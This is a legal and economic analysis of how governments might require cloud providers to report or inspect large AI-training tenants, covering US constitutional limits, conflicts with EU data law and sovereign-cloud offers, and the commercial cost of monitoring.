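Orin Kerr, a Stanford law professor, argued in 2001 that encrypting files cannot create Fourth Amendment protection, even though it seems an obvious way to show that one expects privacy. As Lu recounts, he compared encryption to writing in code or in a foreign language, neither of which the Fourth Amendment has traditionally protected. Police who lawfully hold a letter in a language they can't read do not need a second warrant to translate it.

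Critics reply that encryption is more like a lock, because anyone can learn a language but nobody can work out a well-made key by studying. The owner is therefore shutting people out as well as obscuring the meaning. Some trial courts have compared encrypted files to closed containers, and Lu thinks that reasoning applies more strongly to the cloud, where encryption may be the only lock available.

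Kerr's argument concerns only what officials may do with encrypted data they already hold lawfully. A tenant can have a right to keep officials away from its files whether or not it encrypts them, and after *Chatrie*, that right probably matters more than the encryption. Kerr had supported the government in his *Brief of Professor Orin S. Kerr as Amicus Curiae* (2026), and in Stanford Law School's *Stanford’s Orin Kerr on Court’s Decision Requiring Warrant for Google Location Data* he called the result surprising and "expansive".

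A government might also argue that tenants consented to a search by accepting the provider's terms of service. Courts are divided on this too. In *United States v. Bohannon* (2020), a federal judge in California held that a OneDrive user had consented to Microsoft's scanning by accepting terms that let it open files to enforce its rules. In *United States v. DiTomasso* (2014), a New York judge found that a policy mentioning law enforcement only in passing did not establish consent, but that one stating plainly that the company would help the police did. Kerr thinks terms of service should not count as consent, partly because so few people read them. The Fourth Circuit took a similar view in *Lowers*. According to the Defender Services Office, which supports federal defence lawyers, the court reasoned that a customer who knows Google might look does not necessarily expect the government to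 look.

If a statute required every provider to include the same inspection clause, a frontier developer could argue that it had no choice but to consent, because it could not rent a large cluster anywhere in the country without signing. A court might then doubt that the consent was voluntary. The developer cannot claim that it never read the contract, since its lawyers probably negotiated it.

### Reports and inspections of business records

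Two Supreme Court cases on ordinary businesses are more useful to a drafter than most of the cases about phones. In *California Bankers Association v. Shultz* (1974), banks and their customers challenged the law that makes banks keep records and report large cash transactions. The Court upheld the reporting rules against the banks' Fourth Amendment claim. It did not decide the depositors' own challenge to the domestic reporting rules because they had not shown that they made any reportable transactions. Justice Powell, whose vote helped make the majority, warned that significantly extending the reporting requirements would raise difficult constitutional questions.

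A duty to report every tenant with more than a fixed number of chips closely resembles the banks' duty to report large cash transactions, because it covers only a few items from records the provider already keeps.

In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down, by five votes to four, a city requirement that hotels show their guest registers to police on demand. An owner who refused could go to jail, and the Court held that owners must first have a chance to object before a neutral decision-maker. The hotel owners did not contest the duty to keep the registers. The Court also refused to treat hotels as one of the few closely regulated industries, such as gun dealing and mining, where officials have more freedom to inspect.

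The right at issue in *Patel* belonged to the hotels, not their guests, so a cloud provider could challenge an on-demand inspection of its invoices even if its tenants had no privacy rights in them. This matters especially when the tenant is a foreign company operating abroad, which may have no constitutional rights of its own. A law can address this problem by letting the agency demand records by subpoena and letting the provider ask a judge to narrow or cancel the demand before any penalty applies.

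### Compelled speech

The First Amendment limits the government's power to make people speak as well as its power to silence them. Courts are more lenient when the government requires factual statements in commerce. Under *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), a case about lawyers' advertisements, the government may require a business to disclose purely factual and uncontroversial information if the requirement is justified and not too burdensome.

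Lu expects that a requirement to report a tenant's name, payment details and computing use would easily survive a constitutional challenge. The provider would be stating facts it already records, and the government could defend the requirement on national-security grounds.

A duty to report whether a model could help hackers is riskier, because the provider would have to give an opinion about a system it may be unable to examine. Lu thinks a court might then apply strict scrutiny, which requires the government to show that its rule is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2024) supports that concern, because the Ninth Circuit held that California probably could not make online businesses report whether their services might expose children to harmful material.

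There are good replies to this objection. The California law concerned what people say and read online, whereas a model's hacking ability has little to do with anyone's opinions. Banks have also had to report suspicious transactions to the government for decades, and doing so takes judgment as well as record-keeping. But a drafter can avoid relying on these arguments by having the agency publish technical criteria, require the provider to report the measurements, and decide for itself what they imply.

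Lu's most ambitious claim is that ordering a cloud company to build a backdoor into its encryption would be compelled speech. Apple made a similar argument, among others, in 2016, after the FBI obtained an order requiring it to write software that would bypass the security of a dead attacker's iPhone. The FBI got into the phone another way before the courts settled the point. Lu argues that code can be speech, citing *Junger v. Daley* (2000), in which the Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment covers encryption source code. In Lu's view, a cloud company's encryption also expresses its public commitment to privacy, so a backdoor order would force the company to contradict itself. Such an order would expose every customer's data to find a few dangerous projects, and the customers running those projects could evade it by adding their own encryption.

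This is the weakest part of Lu's case. The programmer in *Junger* wanted to publish code for others to read, while a decryption tool would run on a server where no customer saw it. Many courts distinguish expressive code from code that only performs a function, and some of the scholars Lu cites would put backdoors in the second group. If a rule counted as compelled speech whenever a company had advertised the opposite, almost any product rule could qualify. Since 1994, federal law has required telephone companies to design their networks so that police with legal authority can tap them. But that law doesn't require a company to decrypt messages when it lacks the key, so it is not a precedent for breaking confidential computing.

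### Four mandates, from safest to most exposed

Suppose Congress is considering four laws that would apply to the hypothetical tenant and its 40,000 chips.

1. **Report the order.** Providers must report the identity, chip count and rental period of every tenant above a fixed size. *Smith* and *Shultz* support this law, and the report contains only facts. It needs an exception to the Stored Communications Act and, because of *Patel*, a way to contest follow-up demands. Lu acknowledges the cost of such restraint, which is that regulators learn less about the risks they care about.

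2. **Classify the workload.** Providers must run an approved classifier on cluster telemetry and report the result. The provider would be acting for the government, so the law would depend on a court finding that the readings are not private or that collecting them is reasonable. Coarse readings and a published error rate would help. The law should also say that a flag does not entitle officials to open any files.

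3. **Judge the danger.** Providers must report any model they believe could cause serious harm. This invites a First Amendment challenge, and a vague standard would push providers to open customer files, which adds a Fourth Amendment problem. Congress could avoid most of the trouble by giving the assessment to a government body and requiring the developer to supply the evidence.

4. **Open the code.** Providers must inspect the code and data of every large tenant and build tools to decrypt them where necessary. The law compels a search of material that *Chatrie* suggests is the customer's own, without a warrant or any suspicion. The government could cite *Skinner*, but it would have to explain why less intrusive checks were not enough. If officials have grounds to suspect one tenant, they can ask a judge to order that tenant to produce its code. The tenant holds the keys, and corporations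 have no right to refuse on the ground of self-incrimination.

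## Handling conflicts between home-country mandates and sovereign-cloud promises

Even a US law that survives every constitutional challenge can be hard to apply abroad. AWS, Microsoft and Google together hold 70% of the European cloud market, according to the chair of a French parliamentary inquiry at a May hearing (Assemblée nationale, *Compte rendu n° 44*, 2026). All three offer European customers some form of sovereign cloud, a service built or contracted to keep data and operations under one jurisdiction's control. If the US government ordered one of them to report on a customer in Germany, the provider might be unable to comply without breaking European law or its sovereign-cloud promise.

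### Data, records and cut-offs

European debates about US orders usually concern access to customers' files, but a government might instead demand usage records or order the provider to stop serving a customer. These demands rest on different laws, and a safeguard against one may be useless against another.

| Demand | Must the provider open customer data? | Main US power | Main European obstacle |
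|---|---|---|---|
| Hand over a tenant's stored data | Yes | A warrant | GDPR Article 48 and Data Act Article 32 |
| Report usage records | No | Court orders for one customer; no general duty to report large tenants | Possibly the Data Act, and the provider's contract |
| Cut off service | No | Export controls and sanctions | Mostly the contract |

In June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from using its Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the government's letter gave no details of the security concern behind the order. Mondaq's *EU's Data Sovereignty Response to US AI Bans* explains that Anthropic disabled both models for every customer worldwide because it could not identify users by nationality in real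 time. The Commerce Department lifted the restrictions 18 days later after a review, according to Miller's *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026).

Anthropic supplied models rather than machines, but a cloud company could also comply with a similar order without opening any files. Encryption and European storage would therefore not protect the tenant from such an order.

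### What the CLOUD Act reaches

In 2013 US investigators obtained a warrant for emails that Microsoft stored in Ireland, and Microsoft argued that the warrant did not cover them. Congress settled the question by passing the CLOUD Act in March 2018, while the case was before the Supreme Court. The Act, as quoted in the Court's *United States v. Microsoft Corp*, requires providers to "preserve, backup, or disclose" communications and customer records within their "possession, custody, or control", wherever the data are. Investigators still need the right kind of order, which for the contents of communications is usually a warrant based on probable cause that they contain evidence of a crime, as the Congressional Research Service's *Cross-Border Data Sharing Under the CLOUD Act* explains.

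The CLOUD Act's reach depends on a company's control over data, which *Defining the Scope of Possession Custody or Control* (2020) identifies as the factor that replaced the data's location. Some US courts ask whether the company has a legal right to obtain the data, and others ask whether it can obtain the data in practice. A US parent that wholly owns a German subsidiary would probably have trouble denying control under the legal-right test. Under the practical test, it could cite technical barriers that actually prevented it from obtaining the data.

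European ownership does not fully protect a provider from US data orders. Inside Privacy (2019) notes that US authorities can serve an order on a European company's American subsidiary, and that the order can cover data held by the parent if the subsidiary controls that data.

The US CLOUD Act gives providers a limited right to challenge a disclosure order. The provider must show that the customer is neither a US person nor a US resident, and that disclosure would create a material risk of breaking the law of a "qualifying foreign government". Only governments that have an executive agreement with the United States under the Act can qualify. Britain signed one in 2019 and Australia in 2021, but the EU was still negotiating in 2025. While a court considers the challenge, the provider must preserve the data but does not have to hand it over. A provider that cannot use this challenge can still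 ask the court to weigh the two countries' interests under the older doctrine of comity, though the outcome is hard to predict.

### Why a warrant law does not require monitoring

The CLOUD Act widened the reach of existing orders but did not require providers to collect anything new. A provider that receives a warrant must produce what it already holds. If it has never measured the numerical precision of a tenant's calculations, it has no measurements to disclose. Investigators who want to follow future traffic need a separate order under the Wiretap Act or the Pen Register Act.

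A duty to report every large tenant would need its own legal authority, and the drafters would have to decide whether it covered foreign subsidiaries. US courts presume that a statute applies only within the United States unless Congress clearly indicates otherwise. The 2021 executive order behind Commerce's proposed identity checks defined US persons to include American companies' foreign branches, but a subsidiary incorporated in Germany is a separate legal entity, not a branch. A rule that copied that definition might therefore miss data centres run by foreign subsidiaries, even if its drafters meant to cover them.

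### How European law treats a foreign order

Under Article 48 of the GDPR, an order from a court or authority outside the EU to transfer or disclose personal data is enforceable in the EU only if it rests on an international agreement, such as a mutual legal assistance treaty. According to Cooley's *Guidelines 02/2024 on Article 48 of the GDPR*, the EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2024 on Article 48 GDPR* (2025) apply this rule to requests made directly to private companies, including requests from regulators and national security agencies.

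Under Article 48, a company may still disclose data if it has both a legal basis for the processing and a separate ground for sending the data out of the EU. A US order does not supply the legal basis.

The GDPR hardly applies to a report that a German company rented 40,000 chips. Article 32 of the EU's Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, covers non-personal data held in the EU. Cloud providers must take adequate technical, legal and organisational measures to prevent foreign governments from getting such data where access would conflict with EU or national law. If no international agreement applies, a provider may comply with a foreign decision only when three conditions are met:

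1. The foreign legal system requires the decision to give reasons, be proportionate and be specific, for example by linking it to particular suspects or offences.
2. A court in that country can review the provider's objection.
3. That court can take account of the interests that EU law protects.

The provider must then disclose as little as the request permits. It must also tell the customer beforehand, unless secrecy is necessary for law enforcement.

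A US warrant for one suspect's training code has a reasonable chance of meeting these conditions. A demand for records of every large tenant would probably fail the first, because it isn't tied to a particular suspect or offence. It is less clear whether Article 32 protects a provider's own invoices. Its wording is not limited to customer files, and the Act's preamble mentions trade secrets and contractual promises of confidentiality among the interests at stake. A provider that promises to keep usage records in Europe may therefore strengthen the legal case against complying with a US order.

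European governments make similar demands. The EU's e-evidence regulation, adopted in 2023, lets an authority in one member state order a cloud provider to produce electronic evidence no matter where the data are stored.

### What the companies said under oath

On 10 June 2025 Anton Carniaux, Microsoft France's director of public and legal affairs, appeared before a French Senate inquiry into public procurement. According to a later question in the Assemblée nationale, France's lower house, he said he could not guarantee that French citizens' data held in Microsoft's French data centres would never go to the US government without France's agreement. ActuIA's *Sensitive data and Cloud Act* quotes Microsoft's position as "If we are compelled, we provide the data".

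All three companies gave sworn evidence to the Assemblée nationale's inquiry in May 2026. The inquiry's rapporteur, Cyrielle Chatelain, asked whether they would have to hand over French data if a US judge upheld a demand after every appeal. Corine de Bilbao, the head of Microsoft France, did not answer yes or no. She said that Microsoft contests such demands in court, has never disclosed a European public administration's data, and had one case involving a private company in the previous three years.

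Arnaud David of AWS said the company had never given the US government data belonging to a company or government outside the United States. He argued that a provider can be made to supply only data it can technically access, and that AWS's Nitro hardware prevents such access. Frédéric Geraud de Lescazes of Google said that Google cooperates with judges wherever it operates and answers about 80% of the roughly 15,000 requests it receives in France each year.

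The AWS and Microsoft figures are reassuring about past requests, but they do not remove the legal duty Carniaux described. David's technical argument is stronger for data in a machine's memory than for stored files whose keys AWS manages. It is weaker still for usage records, which a provider must be able to read to bill customers.

### Comparing the sovereign offers

AWS opened its European Sovereign Cloud in January 2026. It is physically and operationally separate from the rest of AWS, and European staff run it day to day. AWS says the cloud could keep working if Europe were cut off from the rest of the world. Microsoft keeps customer data in Europe under its EU Data Boundary and offers versions of its software that run without any outside connection.

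Microsoft and Google also license technology to French companies that run their own clouds. Orange and Capgemini created Bleu, which uses Microsoft's technology, and Thales controls S3NS, which uses Google's.

| Service | Ownership | Staffing | Who can hold the keys? | Exposure to US orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AWS European Sovereign Cloud | Amazon, through European companies | European staff for daily operations | AWS, or an outside company such as Thales | Direct, through the US parent |
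| Microsoft's own European cloud | Microsoft | Depends on the service | Microsoft or the customer | Direct, through the US parent |
| Bleu | Orange and Capgemini | An independent French operator | Bleu or its customers | Indirect, through software supply and any US affiliates |
| S3NS | Controlled by Thales; Google has a non-voting observer | Thales and S3NS | S3NS or its customers | Indirect, in the same ways |

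The French-run services protect data better against a legal demand because Microsoft and Google do not operate them. *Legal Access to the Global Cloud* anticipated this approach, arguing that foreign customers could shelter data from the exclusive reach of US law by changing how their clouds are managed. Protection against a cut-off is less complete because both operators depend on American software, and a US export order could interrupt updates even if it did not stop the machines.

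France's national cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, certifies cloud services under the SecNumCloud standard, which includes ownership rules. According to a government reply published by the Assemblée nationale, qualified operators must not be subject to the extraterritorial laws of a non-EU state. The standard limits non-EU shareholders to 24% each and 39% together. Google accepts that it cannot qualify on its own, but S3NS qualified in December 2025 for infrastructure and some other services.

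### The EU's unfinished rules

The EU has worked for years on its own cloud security certificate, but the scheme was still not final in June 2026, according to Inside Global Tech's *The EU Cloud and AI Development Act in Depth* (2026). Earlier drafts included requirements to protect data from foreign law, and governments disagreed about whether to keep them.

The European Commission revived the idea on 3 June 2026 in its proposed Cloud and AI Development Act. Public bodies would assess the risk of each workload and choose a provider that meets one of four assurance levels.

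| Level | Main requirement | Expected share of public-sector workloads |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Infrastructure and customer data stay in the EU | About 70% |
| 2 | Staff are also in the EU, and the provider prevents foreign access and disruption | About 20% |
| 3 | EU ownership and control, with an exception for approved countries | Most of the rest |
| 4 | EU control of the company and its software, with no exception | About 1% |

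The European Commission's proposed *Annexes to the Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026) would affect monitoring because it defines customer data much more broadly than AWS's standard contract does. Its definition includes metadata and telemetry, which would have to stay in the EU at every level, with some exceptions. From level 2 upwards, auditors would check that contracts limit the use of data to delivering the service and rule out "any other secondary purpose". Those terms would make it hard for a provider to run a workload classifier on that telemetry for a US regulator.

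Level 2 also requires a foreign-controlled provider to show that its parent cannot make it enforce foreign sanctions or embargoes, unless EU or national law recognizes them. An American-owned provider would find this hard to prove while US law can penalize its parent for not complying.

These rules would protect public bodies, not private AI developers, though certain companies in sectors such as energy and health could make similar assessments. A provider that builds one service to meet the standard may also give private tenants the same protections. The proposal was still in the legislative process in November, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service's *Cloud and AI development act* (2026), and Mondaq thinks adoption before 2027 is unlikely. Irion and Warso (2026) argue in *The Cloud and AI Development Act Proposal* that the legislation is more likely to preserve the status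 quo than to reduce Europe's reliance on foreign providers.

### Israel's Nimbus contract

A large customer can also negotiate protection from foreign orders. In October 2025 the Guardian, +972 Magazine and Local Call reported on Project Nimbus, under which Google and Amazon supply cloud services to the Israeli government. *No restrictions and a secret wink*, +972 Magazine's account as republished by The Wire, describes two contract terms found in leaked finance ministry documents. The first barred the companies from restricting how Israel used their products, even if that use broke their terms of service. The second required them to tell Israel secretly if a foreign court ordered them to hand over its data.

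The reported signal was a payment within 24 hours whose size matched the telephone code of the country receiving the data. For the United States, whose code is +1, the company would pay 1,000 shekels, according to the newspaper Dawn. If a company could not reveal even the country, it could pay 100,000 shekels, according to Engadget's *Google and Amazon's Israeli cloud contracts*.

An Amazon spokesperson denied that the company had any such workaround and said it kept legal demands confidential when required. Google denied that it would evade its legal obligations. Its spokesperson has also said that ministries using Nimbus agree to its terms of service and acceptable-use policy, in a statement reproduced in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Israel's leading arms makers required to use Google, Amazon cloud services*. EFF complains that Google has not resolved the contradiction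 between that position and the reported contract.

If the leaked terms are accurate, they would undermine a monitoring scheme because the provider could not suspend the customer for breaking its rules, and the customer might learn of a secret inquiry. A regulator should therefore ask providers whether any contract limits their right to suspend service or requires them to disclose government requests. A law could also make such terms unenforceable, though a foreign government might then buy elsewhere. Microsoft reportedly lost the Nimbus bid partly because it refused some of Israel's demands.

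### Conditions on data centres in the Gulf

The United States has more influence over projects that need American chips. In November 2025, the Commerce Department allowed the Emirati company G42 and the Saudi company Humain to each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips. It made the approvals conditional on "rigorous security and reporting requirements", but did not specify them in its announcement.

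Earlier arrangements suggest what such requirements can cover. When Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 in April 2024, the companies gave security assurances to the US and Emirati governments in a binding agreement. In October 2024 Commerce created an approval programme for foreign data centres. It covered their customers, physical security and cybersecurity, and provided for reports and on-site reviews. These measures were mainly intended to keep chips and computing power away from prohibited users, and they don't show that US officials can read tenants' training code.

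The Gulf approach avoids much of the European conflict because the operator and the host government accept the conditions before the chips arrive. Such conditions would be harder to impose on an existing data centre in Germany, where customers have already signed contracts and EU law applies. The US government could attach conditions to future chip shipments, but European governments might see that as confirmation that they need their own suppliers.

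### The hypothetical tenant in Germany

Suppose the tenant that rented 40,000 chips for "scientific simulation" is a German company using AWS's European Sovereign Cloud. Suppose also that a new US law requires American cloud companies and their subsidiaries to report the name, chip count and rental dates of every tenant with more than 10,000 chips.

AWS has said its sovereign cloud has separate billing and usage-metering systems in the EU, so the American parent may not have the invoice. But executives in the United States probably know about a $432 million order, since somebody had to approve the supply of chips. A report based on what they know would raise fewer problems under the Data Act than an order to retrieve records from Germany, but it could still breach a confidentiality promise to the tenant.

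If the parent needs the German records, the subsidiary should remove the names of individual staff, which resolves most of the GDPR problem. It then has to decide whether Article 32 covers the invoice and whether disclosure would conflict with EU or German law. Because the answer is uncertain, AWS should consult the German authorities and tell the tenant before it reports, unless the US law forbids this.

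The US regulator might next ask whether the tenant is really training a frontier model. To answer, staff in Germany would have to analyse the cluster's telemetry for a foreign government. The basic report did not require this analysis, and a customer could fairly call it a breach of the promise of local control. AWS should refuse unless the tenant agrees or European law requires the analysis.

A US warrant for the tenant's code would fall under the CLOUD Act. Without a qualifying agreement, AWS could not use the Act's special procedure for challenging an order, so it would have to argue comity while also trying to comply with EU law. If the tenant held the only encryption keys, AWS could at most hand over encrypted files.

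An order to stop serving the tenant would be the hardest to resist. The sovereign cloud may be able to run without its American parent, but the parent could face US penalties if the cloud kept serving the tenant. AWS's standard agreement also lets AWS terminate service at a government's request, so a tenant should check whether its sovereign-cloud contract removes that right.

### Ways to avoid the conflict

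The most promising arrangement is for the provider to report to the host government, which then decides what to share with the US government. If EU or German law required AWS to report large orders, AWS would have a legal basis under the GDPR and would not be breaking a promise to obey European law. No such law exists yet, and US officials would have to trust the host government to pass on what it learned. It might not do so if it was funding the training run.

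**Mutual recognition** would address part of that concern. The United States could treat a report under European rules as satisfying its own if both sides used similar thresholds and agreed how quickly to exchange records. The CLOUD Act's executive agreements are a partial precedent, since they let trusted governments send certain orders directly to each other's companies. But they deal with individual criminal investigations, so routine reports on AI training would need a new agreement. Mutual recognition would also not help with countries that have no comparable rule.

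Customer consent is quicker. Large tenants could agree in their contracts that the provider may report their identity and chip-hours to both local and foreign authorities. But this clause would fit poorly with level 2 or higher of the proposed EU framework, where the provider must prevent foreign access to customer data, and tenants that have paid extra for a sovereign cloud have an obvious reason to refuse it.

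A provider could decline those tenants. It would avoid legal trouble but lose some business, and the largest training runs might move to companies that report to nobody. Declining makes more sense as a temporary measure for the few orders that would trigger a US report. The provider should decide before it signs the contract, because withdrawing 40,000 chips halfway through a run would cause the sudden cut-off that the tenant chose a sovereign cloud to avoid.

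## Estimating what monitoring costs in customer trust

A provider that turns away a large tenant to avoid reporting on it knows roughly how much revenue it has given up. It is harder to estimate the losses from monitoring the tenants it keeps, because customers seldom explain why they left, and the provider doesn't hear from those who never signed up. The term "lost trust" also covers several different kinds of loss.

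| Cost | How the provider would notice | Most likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| Customers leave | Cancelled contracts | Content inspection |
| Customers never come | Slower growth, which has many possible causes | Content inspection |
| Customers pay less | Discounts and tougher terms for large tenants | Any check on those tenants |
| Customers hide more | Demand for confidential machines and outside keys | Content inspection or detailed telemetry |
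| Customers sue | Legal fees and damages | Inspection without a clear contractual right |
| Foreign public bodies buy elsewhere | Lost tenders | Any report to the provider's home government |

Some of these effects barely show up in the provider's accounts. A tenant that moves to confidential machines still pays its bill, but the monitoring scheme loses evidence. Price cuts are easier to overlook. A 1% discount on the hypothetical tenant's $432 million order would cost the provider $4.3 million, probably far more than checking the tenant's identity and invoices.

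### The 2013 forecasts

People who expect monitoring to drive customers away often cite the aftermath of the PRISM disclosure. In June 2013 Edward Snowden, a former contractor for the US National Security Agency, revealed that the agency used this programme to obtain data from American internet companies.

Castro (2013), in *How Much Will PRISM Cost the U.S. Cloud Computing Industry?*, forecast that US cloud companies would lose between $21.5 billion and $35 billion over three years. His employer, the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, rounded the lower figure to $22 billion in its announcement (ITIF, 2013). Castro assumed that US companies' share of the cloud market outside the United States would fall from 85% in 2014 to 75% in 2016 even without the PRISM disclosures. He subtracted another 10 percentage points by 2016 for the low estimate and 20 for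 the high one. The high estimate for 2016 alone was a loss of $22.8 billion, or 20% of a $113.9 billion foreign market.

Those percentages came from a survey that the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, ran among its members within weeks of the news. Only 207 respondents were outside the United States, according to iTnews' *US cloud computing industry faces US$35 billion PRISM fallout*. Of these, 10%, or about 21 people, had cancelled a project with a US provider, and 56% said they were less likely to use one. Castro himself called the data thin.

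The research firm Forrester estimated a much larger loss, $180 billion, in *The Cost of PRISM Will Be Larger Than ITIF Projects*. It added losses for non-US providers, whose governments also spy, and for the wider hosting and outsourcing industry. Forrester called the result "probably unrealistic", but Business Insider's *New Report Shows Edward Snowden Is Seriously Damaging U.S. Tech Firms* quoted a report that used the figure as the top of the range of losses for cloud companies.

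By June 2015 the think tank expected losses to "likely far exceed" $35 billion but gave no new figure (Fortune, 2015). Forrester, by contrast, had lowered its forecast to $47 billion over three years in *PRISM's Business Impact*, and was advertising a webinar by Ferrara (2015), *Government Spying Will Cost US Vendors Fewer Billions Than Initial Estimates*. The $47 billion is more than Castro's high estimate, but it covers outsourcing as well as cloud services.

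### What customers did after 2013

US providers kept growing. CRN's *King Of The Cloud* gives AWS's worldwide revenue as $7.9 billion in 2015 and $12.2 billion in 2016. CIO, citing the research firm IDC, reports that US vendors' cloud infrastructure revenue in Western Europe rose two and a half times after the disclosures, to more than $2 billion.

Castro predicted that US companies would lose revenue mainly by failing to attract new customers rather than by losing existing ones, so growth alone does not refute him. Even in his high-loss case, their foreign revenue would have risen slightly, from $60.7 billion in 2014 to $62.6 billion in 2016. Carsten Casper, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, told CIO that the cloud would have grown faster in Europe without distrust of US companies.

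Market share is a better test, because Castro expected the US share to fall. But AWS, Microsoft, Google and IBM increased their combined share of Western European cloud infrastructure by a third, to 40% in 2015. Worldwide, all four were still gaining share in late 2016, according to Synergy Research Group's *Amazon Dominates Public IaaS and Ahead in PaaS* (2016). These figures cover a narrower market than Castro's forecast did.

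Some companies lost business. Business Insider repeats reports that the web host ServInt lost more than half of its overseas clients and that the network equipment maker Cisco expected quarterly revenue to fall 10%. Surveys are less consistent. In those sponsored by the security company Lieberman Software, 48% of respondents were wary of the cloud because of government snooping in 2012, before the disclosures. In 2014, only a third were keeping corporate data out of the cloud for that reason, Capacity Media reports.

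The clearest change was that customers used more encryption. Forrester found that fewer than a third of non-US companies had moved data away from US partners, while more than 90% of those surveyed said the leak had increased their use of encryption. AWS's chief technology officer, Werner Vogels, said it had become easier to persuade European customers to encrypt. Providers also spent money to reassure customers, and Microsoft even let Deutsche Telekom operate one of its German data centres.

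Sales figures are better evidence than surveys of intentions because they show what customers did, but they cannot isolate the effect of the disclosures without a comparison between similar customers or providers, some affected by the news and some not. PRISM was also secret and gave an intelligence agency access to content, so a published rule about chip-hours might provoke a much weaker reaction.

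### European contracts and surveys in 2025 and 2026

Since President Trump returned to office, European governments have begun to write independence from US providers into their tenders. In April 2026 the European Commission awarded four sovereign-cloud contracts worth up to €180 million over six years (The News International, *EU gains momentum in push for cloud sovereignty*, 2026). The Dutch government signed a framework agreement with the German provider StackIT, and Denmark's state railway and several Swiss federal bodies have included sovereignty requirements in their purchases.

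These contracts are real but small. The Commission's awards are worth at most €30 million a year, about 0.05% of a European cloud market worth €61 billion in 2024. Some of that money may still reach an American company, because the project includes S3NS, which runs on Google's technology. *KI-Cloud und GovTech* (Cornelißen, 2026) describes two German public-sector contracts worth up to €250 million each, but those spending limits don't show how much work will move or whether a US provider was doing it before.

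European providers' share of their home market fell from 29% in 2017 to 15% in 2022 and has hardly changed since, according to Synergy Research Group's *European Cloud Providers’ Local Market Share Now Holds Steady at 15%* (2025). In November 2026, Le Monde Informatique's *Cloud souverain* (2026) still put the combined share of AWS, Microsoft and Google above 70%. Contracts signed this year may take time to affect those figures.

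Worldwide results are a poor guide to Europe. *Cloud Market Share Q3* (Haranas, 2026) reports that sales rose 39% at AWS, 48% at Azure and 103% at Google Cloud in the third quarter of 2026. But Fröhlich (2026) warns in *US-Infrastruktur boomt* that an AI boom concentrated in the United States can hide European losses when companies do not publish detailed regional figures. His article is mainly about storage and server makers, but the same problem applies to cloud companies.

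Surveys suggest much more discontent than the contracts do:

- **Businesses.** In a 2026 survey by Bitkom, Germany's digital industry association, 85% of respondents said the country was too dependent on US cloud providers. OpenCloud's *Bitkom Cloud Report 2026* publicised the result, and OpenCloud sells an alternative.
- **Consumers.** Four in five Europeans told Proton, a European competitor of US technology companies, that they consider whether a business uses European technology, according to TechSpot's *Many Europeans would avoid companies that rely on US tech firms* (2026). They were not choosing a cloud provider for an employer.

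European sellers also report higher demand, with Nextcloud citing a fivefold increase since Trump's second term began and T-Systems a more than fourfold increase since mid-2025. Without starting figures, these multiples are of little use for estimating what US providers have lost.

### Fear of inspection and fear of a cut-off

European customers worry that a foreign government will read their data and that the US government will order a provider to stop serving them. News reports often conflate these two worries. The EU's security think tank describes how concern about foreign intelligence access shaped a proposed ownership requirement in the EU's cloud security certificate (EUISS, 2025).

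Executives in IT之家's *欧洲加速摆脱美国云服务依赖* (2026) mostly cite the second worry. Markus Noga of the German provider IONOS said the real value of a sovereign service was not having to fear that someone could switch it off. Christine Knackfuss-Nikolic of T-Systems cited restrictions on exports of AI models and what she described as the International Criminal Court's loss of access to Microsoft services. Both companies profit from these fears, but their customers' tenders reflect the same concerns. Google Cloud reports that public buyers increasingly ask about operational independence and exit arrangements as well as control of encryption keys.

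A provider could therefore lose European public-sector customers over a scheme that examines only invoices, if a report made under the scheme could lead to an order to cut the customer off. Advance notice, a right of appeal and time to move their data might reassure these customers more than a promise not to read their files.

### Would large tenants leave?

Providers treat privacy as a commercial asset. In 2025, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, cited its "business value" when he defended the decision not to open the Israeli military's files, but he gave no estimate of that value. Providers' spending is more persuasive evidence that customers care about privacy. AWS built hardware that locks out its own engineers, which it would have had little reason to do if customers were indifferent.

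Customers have accepted a good deal of monitoring in managed AI services. Google reviews suspicious prompts, and its cloud revenue still doubled in a year. But growth that fast could hide moderate losses, and Anthropic's 30-day retention rule put off some business customers.

Switching providers is also difficult. *Most companies don't think they could leave their main cloud provider quickly* (Hale, 2026) reports widespread doubts about leaving in an emergency. A frontier developer could copy a checkpoint in hours, but it would also need another 40,000 connected chips, would have to adapt its software to them, and might still owe rent on the old cluster.

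That makes a developer unlikely to leave in the middle of a training run. The provider is more likely to lose the customer when the contract ends or when the developer chooses where to train its next model. Newer suppliers such as CoreWeave, SpaceX and Nebius are growing quickly, and a developer with enough money can build its own data centre.

A law that bound every provider in the country would remove the advantage of switching to a domestic rival. It would also have to cover developers' own data centres, or they could escape it by training in-house. Customers could still go abroad, though the largest would have few options in Europe. John Dinsdale, Synergy's chief analyst, argues that no European company has matched the investment of US providers, which spend about €10 billion a quarter in Europe. A ministry that needs a few hundred servers has many more options than a frontier developer.

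### A break-even example

Suppose a provider earns $150 billion a year from cloud services, close to the average for AWS, Azure and Google Cloud at their current rates in Haranas's figures. It is choosing between checking the usage records of its 200 largest tenants and inspecting the content of all its customers. The other figures are illustrative assumptions:

- The 200 tenants bring in 30% of revenue, or $225 million each on average.
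- Every dollar of lost revenue costs the provider 30 cents of profit.
- Checking a large tenant's records and questioning it costs $100,000 a year.
- Automated content inspection costs $100 a year for each of a million customers.
- Either scheme is worth $200 million a year to the provider, in penalties avoided or government payments.

| | Usage records, 200 tenants | Content inspection, all customers |
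|---|---|---|
| Revenue at risk | $45 billion | $150 billion |
| Running cost | $20 million | $100 million |
| Assumed loss of that revenue | 0.5%, or one average tenant | 2% |
| Lost profit | $67.5 million | $900 million |
| Total cost | $87.5 million | $1 billion |
| Loss of revenue at break-even | 1.3% | 0.22% |

The benefit of usage checks would still exceed the lost revenue if two average tenants left over them, but not if three did. Content inspection would lose money if customers withdrew more than about one dollar in every 450 they spend. The $200 million benefit is arbitrary, but the ranking does not depend on it. Usage checks would have to drive away 15 of the 200 tenants to cost more than content inspection does in the table.

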